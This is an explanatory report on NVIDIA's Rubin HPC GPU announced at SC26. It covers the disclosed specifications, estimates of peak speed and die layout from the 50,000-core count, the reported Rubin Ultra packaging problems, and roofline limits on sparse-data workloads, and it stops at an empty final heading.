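# NVIDIA's Rubin HPC GPU: how to read the specifications announced at SC26

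## What NVIDIA announced, and the terms needed to read it

Rubin HPC is a graphics processing unit (GPU) for scientific simulation and data processing. NVIDIA, the American chip company whose GPUs dominate AI computing, announced it on 16 November 2026 and expects it to be available in 2028. HPC stands for high-performance computing, which means using supercomputers for very large calculations, such as modelling the climate or the flow of air over a wing. GPUs began as chips for drawing images on a screen, but they also suit simulation and AI because they do many simple calculations at the same time.

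NVIDIA announced the Rubin HPC GPU at SC26, a supercomputing conference that drew more than 23,000 people to Chicago, according to Lockwood (2026), in *SC'26 recap*. The company published the details on its blog. It also released more than half a dozen software tools for scientists, according to Deutscher (2026), in *At SC26, Nvidia debuts new Rubin HPC chip, scientific research libraries*. One is a library for analysing data from the Event Horizon Telescope, the network of observatories that studies black holes. NVIDIA says the library does in eight minutes work that used to take a month. Researchers can start using the software now, but the chip is about two years away.

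TechSpot's *Nvidia reveals Rubin HPC, a GPU with 50,000+ CUDA cores* (2026) collects the four concrete facts NVIDIA gave about the hardware. The GPU will have more than 50,000 CUDA cores, the small arithmetic units that NVIDIA counts in all its GPUs. It will also have a feature called "sparse data acceleration", which is meant to keep those cores supplied when the numbers they need are scattered through memory. It will connect to other GPUs through the seventh generation of NVLink, NVIDIA's high-speed link, and should arrive in 2028. Peddie's *Nvidia Rubin HPC targets scientific simulation* (2026) lists the intended uses as simulation in climate science, engineering, genomics and finance.

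The Rubin HPC GPU is a different product from Rubin, the data-centre GPU that NVIDIA released in 2026, which this report calls "standard Rubin". Both belong to the Vera Rubin platform, a family of parts that NVIDIA designs to work together, including a conventional processor called the Vera CPU. The two GPUs may not share a design, but standard Rubin is the natural comparison because NVIDIA has published its full specifications.

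### The parts of a GPU

A CUDA core, the smallest part that matters here, is a single arithmetic lane. In each clock cycle it can multiply two single-precision numbers and add a third, which the industry counts as two operations. Each of the 88 cores in a Vera CPU can run its own program, whereas CUDA cores work in groups of 32 that apply the same instruction to different numbers at the same time. If the new chip keeps that grouping, its 50,000 CUDA cores form about 1,560 groups, which can do a lot of arithmetic but are not equivalent to 50,000 CPU cores.

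NVIDIA groups these cores into blocks called streaming multiprocessors (SMs), which are repeated across the chip. Each SM also contains registers (which hold the numbers in use), schedulers that issue instructions, and a small, fast memory that its cores share. TechSpot lists 224 SMs and 28,672 CUDA cores for standard Rubin, which works out to 128 cores per SM.

Each SM also has tensor cores. A CUDA core does one multiply-add at a time, while a tensor core multiplies two small grids of numbers (matrices) in one operation. Neural networks consist mostly of matrix multiplications, so tensor cores do most of the computation in AI. Deutscher lists 898 tensor cores for standard Rubin. The correct figure is probably 896, because standard Rubin has 224 SMs and NVIDIA's recent data-centre GPUs usually have four tensor cores in each.

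All of this circuitry sits on a die, a single piece of silicon. Chip-printing machines can expose only a limited area in one shot, so a designer who wants a larger GPU has to join several dies. Standard Rubin joins two, each at the size limit, according to Lockwood's notes on the chip. The package is the finished part, with the dies and memory mounted on a common base. Buyers and NVIDIA usually call the whole package "a GPU", so NVIDIA's phrase for the new core count, "on a single GPU", could mean one die or several.

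The memory in the package is high-bandwidth memory (HBM): chips stacked on top of one another and placed right beside the dies, so that data have only a short way to travel. A standard Rubin package has eight sites for these stacks, according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA shows off its next-gen Vera Rubin Superchip at GTC Washington*. NVIDIA's specification table gives the total as 288 gigabytes, or 36 gigabytes per stack, with a bandwidth of 19.2 terabytes per second. At that rate the GPU can read its entire memory once in 15 milliseconds. Capacity decides how large a problem fits on one GPU, and bandwidth decides how quickly the cores can get at it. (Lockwood has 22 terabytes per second for the same chip, so published figures can disagree even for a product of the current generation.)

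Precision is the number of bits a chip uses to store each number. FP32, or single precision, uses 32 bits and holds about seven decimal digits. FP64, or double precision, uses 64 bits and holds about sixteen. Adding 1 to 100 million in FP32 gives 100 million, because the 1 falls below the last digit the format can hold. A simulation that makes millions of small additions to large quantities can accumulate large errors this way.

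A GPU's headline speed can mislead most when it is given without the precision, or number format. According to NVIDIA's table, standard Rubin reaches 50,000 trillion operations per second on four-bit numbers, the format for running AI models, but 130 trillion in FP32 and 33 trillion in FP64. The four-bit figure is about 1,500 times the FP64 figure.

### How simulation differs from AI

Training an AI model means repeatedly adjusting billions of internal numbers to improve its outputs. Running the model means using those numbers to compute outputs from new inputs. Both consist largely of multiplying large matrices whose entries are mostly nonzero, and both can use low-precision arithmetic because a small rounding error in one of billions of numbers seldom changes the answer.

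A simulation starts from equations. In molecular dynamics, which follows the motion of atoms, the program calculates the force on every atom from its neighbours, moves each atom a tiny distance, and repeats from the new positions. Each step covers roughly a femtosecond (a millionth of a billionth of a second), so simulating a microsecond takes about a billion steps, and errors in each step carry over into the next. Simulating how atoms and molecules move takes up more than 20 percent of the workload on the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, according to the Simons Foundation's *Mathematicians Unleash Multifold Speed Boost for Supercomputer Simulations of Molecules* (2026).

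NVIDIA says its target workloads, such as climate models and financial risk calculations, fetch a few scattered values from a huge dataset, calculate something and repeat this an enormous number of times, with the cores often sitting idle until the next values arrive. That is a fair description of a lot of HPC, but not all of it. Three days before the Rubin HPC announcement, NVIDIA wrote on its technical blog that many simulations in molecular chemistry and materials science spend most of their time on dense matrix arithmetic in high precision. Such codes need FP64 speed more than help with scattered data. Whether Rubin HPC suits a given laboratory will depend a good deal on which kind of code the laboratory runs.

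The AI and HPC markets have favoured increasingly different chip designs for some time. When NVIDIA (2026) introduced the Rubin platform in January, it emphasised the economics of AI. It claimed up to ten times lower cost for each token (word fragment) that a model processes, and a quarter as many GPUs to train certain large models, both compared with the preceding Blackwell generation. In June a further release from NVIDIA (2026) pitched the same platform to supercomputing centres, promising 7 exaflops of "AI for Science" and 5 petaflops of native FP64 in one rack. An exaflop is a thousand petaflops, so the AI figure is 1,400 times the FP64 figure. ADMIN Magazine's *SC25 Highlights* describes how NVIDIA's rival AMD has already split its line into one GPU for AI and another for FP64 work. Rubin HPC looks like a move in the same direction. Lilly (2026), in *NVIDIA Reveals Rubin HPC GPU With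 NVLink 7*, also reads it as a chip tailored to HPC rather than to training and running AI models.

### What NVIDIA disclosed and what it left out

With the vocabulary in hand, the announcement fits into a small table. Each row keeps to one aspect of the chip.

| Disclosed | Said without detail | Undisclosed |
|---|---|---|
| More than 50,000 CUDA cores "on a single GPU" | "3x the performance of NVIDIA Blackwell" | FP64 speed, clock speed, die layout, manufacturing process |
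| Sparse data acceleration, for sparse matrices, stencil computations, sorting and reductions | "Balanced design" | Memory capacity and memory bandwidth |
| Seventh-generation NVLink | | NVLink bandwidth |
| Availability expected in 2028 | | Power and price |

Nobody can check the claims in the middle column yet. NVIDIA uses "balanced design" to mean that the chip's ability to move data grows along with its ability to calculate. That is the right goal for the workloads NVIDIA describes, but checking it requires the chip's memory bandwidth and calculating speed, and NVIDIA has published neither. The Blackwell comparison comes from a social media post that Lilly reproduces, and it doesn't include a workload or number format.

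Of the items in the right-hand column, TechSpot points out the missing memory and FP64 figures and the unconfirmed layout, and Peddie adds power and price. Power matters because many HPC centres work under a fixed power budget, which is the starting point of NVIDIA's *Connecting Energy Use to Scientific Output with Science per Joule* (2026). Suppose a centre has one megawatt for its GPUs. It could run 500 GPUs at 2 kilowatts each, but only 250 at 4 kilowatts (both wattages are invented). If the 4-kilowatt GPU were twice as fast as the 2-kilowatt one, the centre's total computing speed would be the same with either.

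Companies often settle clock speed, power and price late, and this chip is about two years from sale, so these gaps aren't suspicious in themselves. But they mean a buyer can't yet estimate how fast any particular program would run on the chip.

The Russian trade report *NVIDIA анонсировала ускоритель Rubin HPC для моделирования и обработки данных* (ServerNews, 2026) says that NVIDIA describes a node, the basic unit of a supercomputer, as having four Rubin HPC GPUs and two Vera CPUs. That would give each node more than 200,000 CUDA cores. Only ServerNews reports this, but it is plausible because NVIDIA already sells the standard Rubin GPU in the same arrangement, as Vera Rubin NVL4.

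### The argument from AI agents

The money is in AI, but NVIDIA expects AI to create demand for a simulation chip. It expects research teams to use AI agents, programs in which a language model plans and carries out a task over many steps, to propose candidate materials, molecules and designs. Agents can propose far more candidates than people could, and each one has to be simulated before anyone pays for a laboratory experiment or a prototype. More agents therefore mean more simulations and more demand for GPUs. Ian Buck, the NVIDIA vice president responsible for HPC, said in a statement that Deutscher quotes that for agents working on scientific problems, "faster simulation means faster discovery".

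The argument is reasonable, but NVIDIA gave no measurements to support it. The announcement doesn't include the number of extra candidates that agents would generate or the number of teams that would use the chip. *NVIDIA Announces Rubin HPC, a GPU with More Than 50,000 CUDA Cores* (2026), AiSeek's digest of NVIDIA's post, makes the same observation. NVIDIA also sells the GPUs whose demand it is predicting.

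There is good evidence that agents have reached supercomputers. Lockwood, who works at the storage company VAST Data, found that agents were the dominant topic of SC26, and reports that users had begun running coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex on HPC systems before most centres were ready for them. The strongest figures in Lockwood's account come from Zheng and colleagues at Harvard, who sampled activity on login nodes five times a second and separated agents' activity from people's. Agents called file utilities 49 times as often as people did and ran 5.9 times as many recursive text searches. But login nodes are the shared machines where users prepare and submit their work, while the simulations themselves run elsewhere. The study therefore shows that agents use file systems heavily, but not that they have increased the number of simulations, which NVIDIA's argument depends on.

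The weakest step is probably the one from "more candidates" to "more simulations". Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a team simulates 100 molecules a month at 10 GPU-hours each, for a total of 1,000 GPU-hours. If agents raise the number of candidates to 10,000 and the team simulates every one, the total rises a hundredfold. If an AI filter that takes little compute first removes 95 percent of them, 500 full simulations remain and the total rises only fivefold. Demand grows in both cases, but the difference matters to a centre planning its next machine.

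Budgets also limit how much simulation agents can request. *SC26*, an analysis from the research firm Futurum (Burke, 2026), gives a rather different picture of the same conference, in which narrow scientific targets, the need to validate results and limits on construction push buyers towards "right-sized" systems. Those systems may well contain Rubin HPC GPUs, so the analysis doesn't refute NVIDIA, but it suggests that agents' demand for simulation won't automatically lead to purchases.

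### Labelling the claims

Coverage of an unreleased chip often mixes what the company said with what other people inferred, so from here on this report gives the origin of each statement about Rubin HPC. "More than 50,000 CUDA cores" is NVIDIA's statement. Kampman (2026), in *Nvidia announces Rubin HPC GPU with 'record number of CUDA cores'*, inferred a four-die layout from the core count, but NVIDIA has not confirmed that layout. The figure of 200,000 cores per node is calculated from a configuration that only ServerNews reports. Where a calculation in this report uses a figure from standard Rubin, such as its 128 cores per SM, the text marks that figure as an assumption, because NVIDIA may change it before 2028.

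## What the core count implies about speed and chip design

The core count is the only figure NVIDIA has published about the inside of Rubin HPC, so most guesses about the chip start from it. With some assumptions from standard Rubin, it gives a rough peak speed and narrows down the possible chip designs, but it doesn't determine the number of dies.

### From cores to SMs

Assuming Rubin HPC keeps standard Rubin's 128 CUDA cores per SM, it would need at least 391 SMs to reach 50,000 cores (50,000 / 128 = 390.6, rounded up), for a total of 50,048 cores. That would be 167 more SMs than standard Rubin's 224. The increase in cores is at least 74 percent, as TechSpot calculated.

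The actual SM count will probably be slightly different, because NVIDIA lays out SMs in pairs and groups the pairs into larger clusters. A chip with 392 SMs, for instance, would have 50,176 cores and would divide evenly between two or four dies. The core count is probably not far above 50,000, because a company with a 57,000-core chip would normally advertise "more than 55,000". This is weak evidence, though, since NVIDIA usually switches off some of the SMs in the chips it sells, and two years ahead it may not know how many active SMs it can promise.

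Core counts can be compared across chips only if the cores do the same amount of work. NVIDIA's article on the Rubin architecture confirms that standard Rubin has 896 tensor cores. That is four per SM, the same as Blackwell, but each Rubin tensor core does twice as much work per clock cycle.

CUDA cores are safer to compare because each one does one multiply-add per cycle, but they are only part of an SM. According to the same article, a Rubin SM calculates FP32 exponentials twice as fast as an original Blackwell SM, although both have 128 CUDA cores, because separate circuits calculate exponentials. A combustion simulation constantly calculates exponentials to get chemical reaction rates, so it could gain from such a change without more cores.

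### Peak speed in single precision

The peak FP32 speed of a GPU follows from a short formula:

peak speed = CUDA cores × 2 operations × clock speed

The 2 stands for the multiply and the add, and the clock speed is the number of cycles per second. NVIDIA hasn't given a clock speed for Rubin HPC, but we can use the formula to calculate one for standard Rubin. NVIDIA's specification table lists standard Rubin at 130 teraflops (trillion operations per second) in FP32. Dividing that by 28,672 × 2 gives about 2.27 billion cycles per second, or 2.27 gigahertz.

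If Rubin HPC ran at that clock, which is again an assumption, its peak would be:

50,000 × 2 × 2.27 billion = 227 trillion operations per second

That is 227 teraflops, about 1.74 times the figure for standard Rubin. This matches the ratio of core counts because both chips run at the same clock speed.

The estimated peak changes by 10 teraflops for every 0.1 gigahertz, so it would be 180 teraflops at 1.8 gigahertz and 250 at 2.5 gigahertz. The lower end is plausible because designers of very wide chips often choose a slower clock to limit power use. A faster clock usually needs a higher voltage, and the power a chip draws rises roughly with the clock and with the square of the voltage. With 50,000 cores, Rubin HPC could match standard Rubin's 130 teraflops at only 1.3 gigahertz, probably with less power. A supercomputing centre with a fixed power budget might well give up some of the extra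 speed to save power. NVIDIA hasn't indicated which it will favour.

Real programs run below the peak, often far below it. The formula assumes that every core starts a multiply-add in every cycle, so a program that only adds numbers reaches half the peak. Branches can slow it further. If half the cores in a group of 32 have to follow one path through the program and half another, the group runs the two paths one after the other, leaving half its cores idle each time. A program that only adds and has such a branch at every step would reach only a quarter of the peak, or about 57 teraflops out of 227. Many simulations also spend much of their time waiting for memory, which extra cores can't fix. And because NVIDIA counts CUDA cores in single precision, you can't work out FP64 speed from the count.

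### Testing the claim of "3x Blackwell"

In a social media post that Lilly reproduces, NVIDIA promises "3x the performance of NVIDIA Blackwell". The core count can be used to test this, but the answer depends on which Blackwell NVIDIA means. The B200, the main data-centre model, has 148 working SMs with 128 CUDA cores each, or 18,944 in total. NVIDIA describes the later Blackwell Ultra design as having 160 SMs, or 20,480 cores. The name also covers graphics cards, including the RTX PRO 6000 workstation card, which has 24,064 cores.

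A total of 50,000 cores is 2.6, 2.4 and 2.1 times those three counts, respectively, so it is less than triple any of them. Rubin HPC would need 56,832 cores to triple the B200's count.

A higher clock could make up the difference. NVIDIA lists the B200 at 75 to 80 teraflops in FP32, depending on the system, and the estimate of 227 teraflops for Rubin HPC is 2.8 to 3.0 times that. The threefold claim may therefore be just a rounded ratio of peak FP32 speeds, with Rubin HPC running at about the same clock as standard Rubin. If so, it excludes any gain from sparse data acceleration, and programs that benefit from that feature could speed up more than threefold. NVIDIA may equally have projected the speed of a particular simulation, in which case the match with peak FP32 is a coincidence.

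Standard Rubin's advantage over the Blackwell B200 depends heavily on the measure. According to Wccftech, it runs AI models in NVIDIA's four-bit format 5 times as fast, trains them 3.5 times as fast and has 2.8 times the memory bandwidth. It has only 1.5 times as many CUDA cores.

A program that spends nearly all its time waiting for memory speeds up roughly in line with bandwidth, so it should run about 2.8 times as fast on standard Rubin as on Blackwell. If NVIDIA's "3x" over Blackwell refers to such a program, Rubin HPC would be only about 7 percent faster than standard Rubin, which goes on sale two years earlier. (The 2.8 assumes the 22 terabytes per second in NVIDIA's architecture article. With the 19.2 in its specification table, standard Rubin's advantage over Blackwell falls to 2.4 times and Rubin HPC's lead over standard Rubin rises to 25 percent.) If the claim refers to peak FP32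 speed, that lead is about 74 percent. Buyers choosing between the two Rubin chips need to know which applies, but the post doesn't specify the workload or the Blackwell model. It also doesn't mention standard Rubin, the chip most buyers will compare with Rubin HPC.

### Why a large GPU needs several dies

The machines that print circuits onto silicon wafers limit the size of a die. The largest rectangle they can expose at once is 26 by 33 millimetres, or 858 square millimetres. Each of standard Rubin's two dies is already about that large, so to add SMs NVIDIA has to pack the circuits more tightly, remove something else or add another die.

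Splitting a chip into several dies also lowers its cost by raising the yield, the share of dies that work. Defects fall on the wafer more or less at random, so a larger die is more likely to have one. If a factory averages 0.1 defects per square centimetre (an invented but reasonable rate), the chance that a die of area A has none is e^(−0.1 × A). That chance is 42 percent for a die that fills the whole rectangle, at 8.58 square centimetres, 65 percent for a die half that size, and 3 percent for an imaginary die four times the full size.

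Joining dies avoids this because the manufacturer can test each die first and use only the good ones. GPUs also tolerate defects better than the formula suggests, since the manufacturer can switch off a faulty SM and use the rest of the die. The die in NVIDIA's H100, the data-centre GPU before Blackwell, has 144 SMs, but the main version uses only 132.

The disadvantage is that data passing between dies has to travel further, which takes more time and energy. NVIDIA joins the two dies of standard Rubin with a link called the High-Bandwidth Interface, which is fast enough for software to treat them as one GPU. With four dies, some data might have to cross more than one link, and NVIDIA would have to fit more links and memory stacks into one package.

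### How many dies 50,000 cores would need

Each standard Rubin die has 112 working SMs and therefore 14,336 CUDA cores, so 50,000 cores would take about three and a half dies. The table assumes 128 cores per SM. It shows the total core count for one to four of these dies, and how many SMs each die would need for the package to pass 50,000 cores.

| Dies | Cores at 112 SMs per die | SMs per die needed to pass 50,000 | Change from standard Rubin's 112 |
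|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14,336 | 391 | 3.5 times as many |
| 2 | 28,672 | 196 | 75% more |
| 3 | 43,008 | 131 | 17% more |
| 4 | 57,344 | 98 | 12.5% fewer |

Four is the only number of dies that fits the core count unless NVIDIA changed the SM or put more SMs on each die. That is enough to explain why Kampman, at Tom's Hardware, inferred a four-die layout. With four dies, NVIDIA could switch off 14 of the 112 SMs on each and still pass 50,000 cores, which would let it use dies with too many faults for standard Rubin. With every SM enabled, the total of 57,344 cores would be 3.03 times the B200's count. That would fit the "3x" claim, but 50,000 cores at a higher clock would fit it about as well.

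TechSpot is more cautious than Kampman. It says the count suggests several dies but notes that the image NVIDIA released doesn't appear to show a multi-die design. The image is weak evidence against several dies, because companies often illustrate a chip two years from sale with a simplified drawing, and the picture in Kampman's article is labeled "a representation of the Rubin HPC GPU".

Wedelek (2026) writes in *Nvidia zapowiada Rubina dla naukowców*, on the Polish site TwojePC, that all the cores are on one piece of silicon. Standard Rubin fits 112 SMs on a die that is already at the size limit, so a single-die Rubin HPC would have to fit 391 in the same area. No manufacturing process due by 2028 comes close to that density.

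Wedelek probably translated NVIDIA's phrase "on a single GPU" a little freely. Other outlets have done much the same, with Lilly putting the cores on "a single processor" and ServerNews putting them on one chip. NVIDIA has also used "GPU" inconsistently. In 2025 it counted each die as a GPU when naming its upcoming racks, then went back to counting packages. None of these phrases is independent evidence about the layout, which NVIDIA has not confirmed.

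### Other ways to reach 50,000

Four dies is the simplest answer only if everything else matches standard Rubin. NVIDIA has about two years and could change the manufacturing process, the contents of each SM or the number of cores per SM.

A denser process would put more SMs on each die. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs, builds the standard Rubin dies on a 3-nanometre process. It advertises that its 2-nanometre process fits at least 15 percent more circuitry in the same area, and that its A16 process adds another 7 to 10 percent. A 2-nanometre die would have about 129 SMs instead of 112, so three would have 386, just short of the 391 required. Three A16 dies would be enough, with 413 to 425 SMs, or roughly 53,000 to 54,000 cores, but NVIDIA has never sold a data-centre GPU with three compute dies. Two A16 dies would fall far short, at about 36,000 cores.

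NVIDIA could also make room by removing tensor cores, since a chip for simulation may not need as many as a chip for AI. To fit 196 SMs on a die that now has 112, each SM would have to shrink by 43 percent. On A16, which would itself shrink the circuits, changes to the SM's design would have to save only about 30 percent. NVIDIA doesn't publish the share of an SM that its tensor cores occupy, so nobody outside the company can say whether removing some or all of them would save that much. Removing them would also reduce emulated FP64 performance, because the emulation runs on tensor cores.

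The third possibility is to put more CUDA cores in each SM. With 256 per SM, Rubin HPC would need only 196 SMs (50,000 / 256 = 195.3), fewer than standard Rubin has. Two dies with 98 SMs each would be enough, provided the larger SMs fit.

NVIDIA has doubled the number of CUDA cores per SM before. In its Turing gaming chips of 2018, each SM had 64 lanes for single-precision arithmetic and 64 for whole numbers. In the Ampere gaming chips of 2020, NVIDIA made the whole-number lanes able to do single-precision arithmetic too, and began counting 128 CUDA cores per SM. The Turing-based RTX 2080 Ti and the Ampere-based RTX 3080 both have 68 SMs, but the core count rose from 4,352 to 8,704. Peak FP32 speed slightly more than doubled, from about 13 to 30 teraflops, but reviewers found the newer card only around 30 percent faster in demanding games. The shared lanes still had to handle whole-number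 arithmetic, and memory bandwidth hadn't doubled.

Ampere also shows that NVIDIA can make this change in one product line and not in another. The Ampere data-centre chip, the A100, stayed at 64 CUDA cores per SM, and the data-centre line moved to 128 only with the H100 in 2022.

Doubling the cores per SM again would be harder than it was with Ampere. Each SM has four schedulers, and each scheduler can start one instruction per cycle for a group of 32 cores. A modern SM with 128 cores therefore already uses everything its schedulers can issue, whereas Turing's schedulers had unused slots. To support 256 cores, NVIDIA would need either more schedulers or instructions that each process two numbers per core, along with registers fast enough to supply them. These changes are possible, but they would take up more chip area than the Ampere precedent suggests.

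If NVIDIA did double the cores in each SM, many programs would speed up by less than the increase in core count. With the same registers and fast local memory in each SM, each core would have half as much of both. On scattered data, which NVIDIA says the chip is for, the extra cores might spend much of their time waiting. A four-die chip could have the same advertised core count but would be a rather different machine, with twice the registers and local memory of standard Rubin (with all its SMs working).

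### What happened to the four-die Rubin Ultra

NVIDIA has already tried to build a GPU with four compute dies, Rubin Ultra, which was planned for 2027 as the successor to standard Rubin for AI. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia demonstrates Rubin Ultra tray* describes the version NVIDIA showed, which had all four dies and a terabyte of memory in one package. With as many CUDA cores per die as standard Rubin, it would have had 57,344, so Rubin HPC would not have been the first NVIDIA design with more than 50,000.

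Doubts about that design surfaced in the spring of 2026. According to TrendForce, the Taiwanese newspaper Commercial Times reported that factories were planning for a two-die Rubin Ultra, with no overall cut in the number of wafers. A post by Nystedt (2026) summarises Taiwanese coverage that put the four-die package at 7.5 to 8 times the area of the largest printable die, which would be a square about 8 centimetres on each side. The package combines materials that expand by different amounts when heated, so it bends, and larger packages bend more. TweakTown's *NVIDIA's Rubin Ultra reportedly sticking to a dual-die design* mentions reports of this warping.

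At the end of June, *Nvidia reportedly cancels quad-die Rubin Ultra GPU in favor of dual-GPU design* (Shilov, 2026) cited the research firm SemiAnalysis as saying that NVIDIA had dropped the four-die version over concerns about manufacturing it. The article also pointed to the difficulty of connecting and cooling four such dies. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra slips to 2028*, published about a week later, treats the decision as made. But all of this coverage relies on SemiAnalysis and unnamed people in the supply chain.

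Larger packages are harder to assemble, even if every die is good. Standard Rubin's package has ten large parts: two compute dies and eight memory stacks. The four-die Rubin Ultra reportedly had sixteen stacks, for a total of twenty parts. If each part attaches 99 percent of the time (an invented figure), 90 percent of the ten-part packages work but only 82 percent of the twenty-part ones. Each failure of the larger package also wastes twice as much silicon and memory, at a time when memory is scarce and expensive.

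Rubin Ultra's reported replacement keeps four dies but splits them between two packages on a single board, according to Zuhair's *NVIDIA's Rubin Ultra Reportedly Scaled Back to Dual-Die Design*. Rubin HPC could in principle do the same, since two standard Rubin packages together have 57,344 cores. However, NVIDIA would have to call two packages "a single GPU", which it doesn't do for standard Rubin. The four-GPU node that ServerNews describes doesn't suggest this design either, since the node would need eight packages instead of four.

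The change to Rubin Ultra weakens Kampman's inference considerably. If NVIDIA found it too difficult to put four large dies in one package for 2027, a matching core count isn't enough reason to assume it will manage this in 2028. But another year does matter. TSMC said in 2025 that in 2027 it planned to offer packages up to 9.5 times the area of the largest printable die, which would be enough for the design Nystedt describes. Four dies for Rubin HPC could also be smaller than Rubin Ultra's. With only 98 SMs each and a 2-nanometre process, they would each be about three-quarters the area of a standard Rubin die (98 / 112 / 1.15 = 0.76). And NVIDIA will presumably sell far fewer simulation chips than AI chips, so it could accept a lower yield if the price were high enough.

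On current evidence, four dies is still the most likely layout because it requires the fewest changes to the SM. Two dies with redesigned SMs is almost as likely. That layout would avoid the packaging that reportedly proved too difficult for Rubin Ultra, and a chip for a different market is a natural place to redesign the SM.

### Disclosures that would settle the layout

NVIDIA could settle the question by publishing two or three numbers. The table gives rough predictions for the main candidates. The transistor estimates start from NVIDIA's figure of 336 billion for standard Rubin, or 168 billion per die. They cover processes from the present one to A16, except that the three-die layout needs a denser process than the present one. The lower figure for four dies assumes that each die has only the SMs it needs.

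| Layout | SMs | Transistors |
|---|---|---|
| Four dies, 128 cores per SM | at least 391 | about 590 billion or more |
| Three dies on a denser process, 128 cores per SM | at least 391 | 580 to 640 billion |
| Two dies with smaller SMs, 128 cores per SM | at least 391 | 340 to 430 billion |
| Two dies, 256 cores per SM | at least 196 | 340 to 430 billion |

An SM count near 200 would mean that NVIDIA had doubled the cores in each SM, while a count near 400 would mean that it hadn't. The transistor count would distinguish a two-die chip from one with three or four dies, because two dies couldn't plausibly hold 580 billion transistors on any process due by 2028. Neither count would reliably show whether the chip had three dies or four.

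A photograph of the bare silicon would be the best evidence of the chip's design. It would show the number of dies directly, and an experienced reader could measure the share of each SM that the tensor cores occupy. The size of the package is a weaker clue, since memory stacks take up much of the space, but a package close to the 8-centimetre square reported for Rubin Ultra would point to four large dies. Even without a photograph, NVIDIA may provide the information itself. It published the SM and transistor counts of standard Rubin in an article on that chip's architecture, and a similar article on Rubin HPC would probably include most of these details.

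## What sparse data acceleration could do for simulation codes

Extra cores speed up a program only if its data arrive in time. NVIDIA presents sparse data acceleration as the feature that will keep Rubin HPC's cores supplied with data, but it hasn't explained how the feature works. It says sparse matrix operations, stencil computations, sorting and reductions should run faster. Programmers have studied all four for decades, so we can estimate how much any hardware of this kind could help.

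Programs that fetch scattered values often leave the cores waiting, because a value from HBM takes several hundred clock cycles to reach them. To limit this idle time, a GPU gives each SM many threads (a thread is the work of one lane) and runs some while others wait.

That works only if enough fetches are under way at once. If we reasonably assume that each fetch takes half a microsecond, using all of standard Rubin's 22 terabytes per second requires 11 megabytes to be in transit at any moment. At 32 bytes per fetch, that is about 344,000 fetches, or 1,535 per SM. An SM in NVIDIA's recent data-centre GPUs holds at most 2,048 threads, and a complicated program may have room for only 512, because each thread needs its own registers. If each of those 512 threads waits for one fetch at a time, the program gets a third of the bandwidth.

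### The four operations

A sparse matrix is a grid of numbers that are mostly zero. Suppose an engineer divides a metal block into a million cells and calculates how heat flows between them. The matrix has a row and a column for every cell, or a trillion entries. But each cell exchanges heat only with its six neighbours, so each row has seven nonzero entries, including one for the cell itself. Storing every entry in FP64 would take 8 terabytes. Programs instead store only the seven million nonzeros, each with its column number, which takes 84 megabytes.

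The most common operation is to multiply such a matrix by a vector, here the list of a million temperatures. The program reads the nonzeros from memory in order and looks up the temperature for each column number. If a row has nonzeros in columns 12, 5,040 and 880,000, the program needs three temperatures that are far apart in memory. The look-ups are most scattered for irregular meshes, such as those around an aircraft wing, where neighbouring cells can have very different numbers.

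A stencil computation updates every point of a regular grid from its neighbours, always in the same pattern. Weather models do this with temperature, wind and humidity. On a grid with 1,000 points in each direction and 8 bytes per point, a point's neighbours are 8 bytes away in memory in one direction, 8 kilobytes in the second and 8 megabytes in the third. The accesses are spread out but predictable. Each value also contributes to seven updates, so the GPU can avoid a lot of memory traffic by keeping it in cache, the fast on-die memory that holds recently used data.

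Particle simulations sort particles by location so that particles close together in space are also close together in memory, and genomics programs sort DNA fragments by position. GPUs usually use radix sort, which sorts by one digit at a time. To sort 32, 17, 12 and 37, it first orders them by the last digit (32, 12, 17, 37) and then by the first (12, 17, 32, 37). Each pass reads the list in order but writes the items to scattered locations in memory.

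A reduction combines many numbers into one, such as the total energy of a simulated gas. The GPU adds the numbers in pairs, so eight become four, then two, then one, and a million take 20 rounds. A plain sum like this reads memory in order. A grouped reduction, such as adding up the mass of the particles in each cell, accesses scattered memory locations. Many cores may also need to update the same total, which they must do one at a time.

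All four operations do very little arithmetic for each byte they move, but not all of them involve scattered access.

### The roofline bound

Arithmetic intensity is the number of operations a program performs per byte it moves from memory. Williams, Waterman and Patterson used it in *Roofline* (2009) to set an upper limit on a program's speed:

attainable speed = the lesser of peak arithmetic speed and (memory bandwidth × arithmetic intensity)

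Standard Rubin peaks at 33 teraflops in FP64 and has 22 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth. A code reaches both limits at 1.5 operations per byte (33 / 22). If it does fewer operations per byte, memory bandwidth limits its speed, so extra cores make no difference.

Multiplying a sparse matrix by a vector is far below it. For each nonzero, the program reads an 8-byte value and a 4-byte column number, then does one multiply and one add. That is 2 operations per 12 bytes, or 0.17 per byte, so the bound is:

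22 trillion bytes per second × 2/12 = 3.7 trillion operations per second

That is 3.7 teraflops, 11 percent of the FP64 peak. (With the 19.2 terabytes per second in NVIDIA's specification table, it would be 3.2.)

This calculation leaves out the look-ups in the vector, as if they all came from cache. Look-ups that go to memory instead can slow the program a lot, because NVIDIA's GPUs fetch data from memory in units of at least 32 bytes. A program that needs a single 8-byte temperature also receives 24 bytes that it may never use. If those 24 bytes go unused in every fetch, standard Rubin's 22 terabytes per second deliver only 5.5 terabytes per second of useful data. The table shows the effect on the sparse multiplication.

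| Source of each vector value | Bytes moved per nonzero | Upper limit on standard Rubin |
|---|---|---|
| Cache | 12 | 3.7 teraflops |
| Memory, if it could deliver 8 bytes at a time | 20 | 2.2 teraflops |
| Memory, 32 bytes at a time | 44 | 1.0 teraflops |

When memory is the limit, better handling of scattered data could improve performance here by at most a factor of about 3.7, the ratio between the top and bottom rows. A program whose look-ups already come from cache would gain nothing. Going beyond 3.7 teraflops would take more bandwidth or a more compact way of storing the matrix.

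The other operations have similar limits. Adding up a list of FP64 numbers takes one operation per 8 bytes, so it can reach at most 2.75 teraflops. A simple seven-point stencil does about 8 operations per point. With perfect caching, it reads and writes each point once, which moves 16 bytes and allows up to 11 teraflops. Without caching, it moves 64 bytes per point and can reach only 2.75 teraflops. Sorting involves almost no floating-point arithmetic, so its limit is better measured in numbers sorted per second. A sort that makes four passes over 32-bit numbers moves 32 bytes per number, so it can sort at most about 690 billion numbers per second.

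By contrast, multiplying two dense matrices with 10,000 rows and columns takes about 830 operations per byte, if the program moves each matrix only once. Memory bandwidth hardly limits this calculation, so the GPU can run close to its peak speed.

### How far real machines fall below their peak

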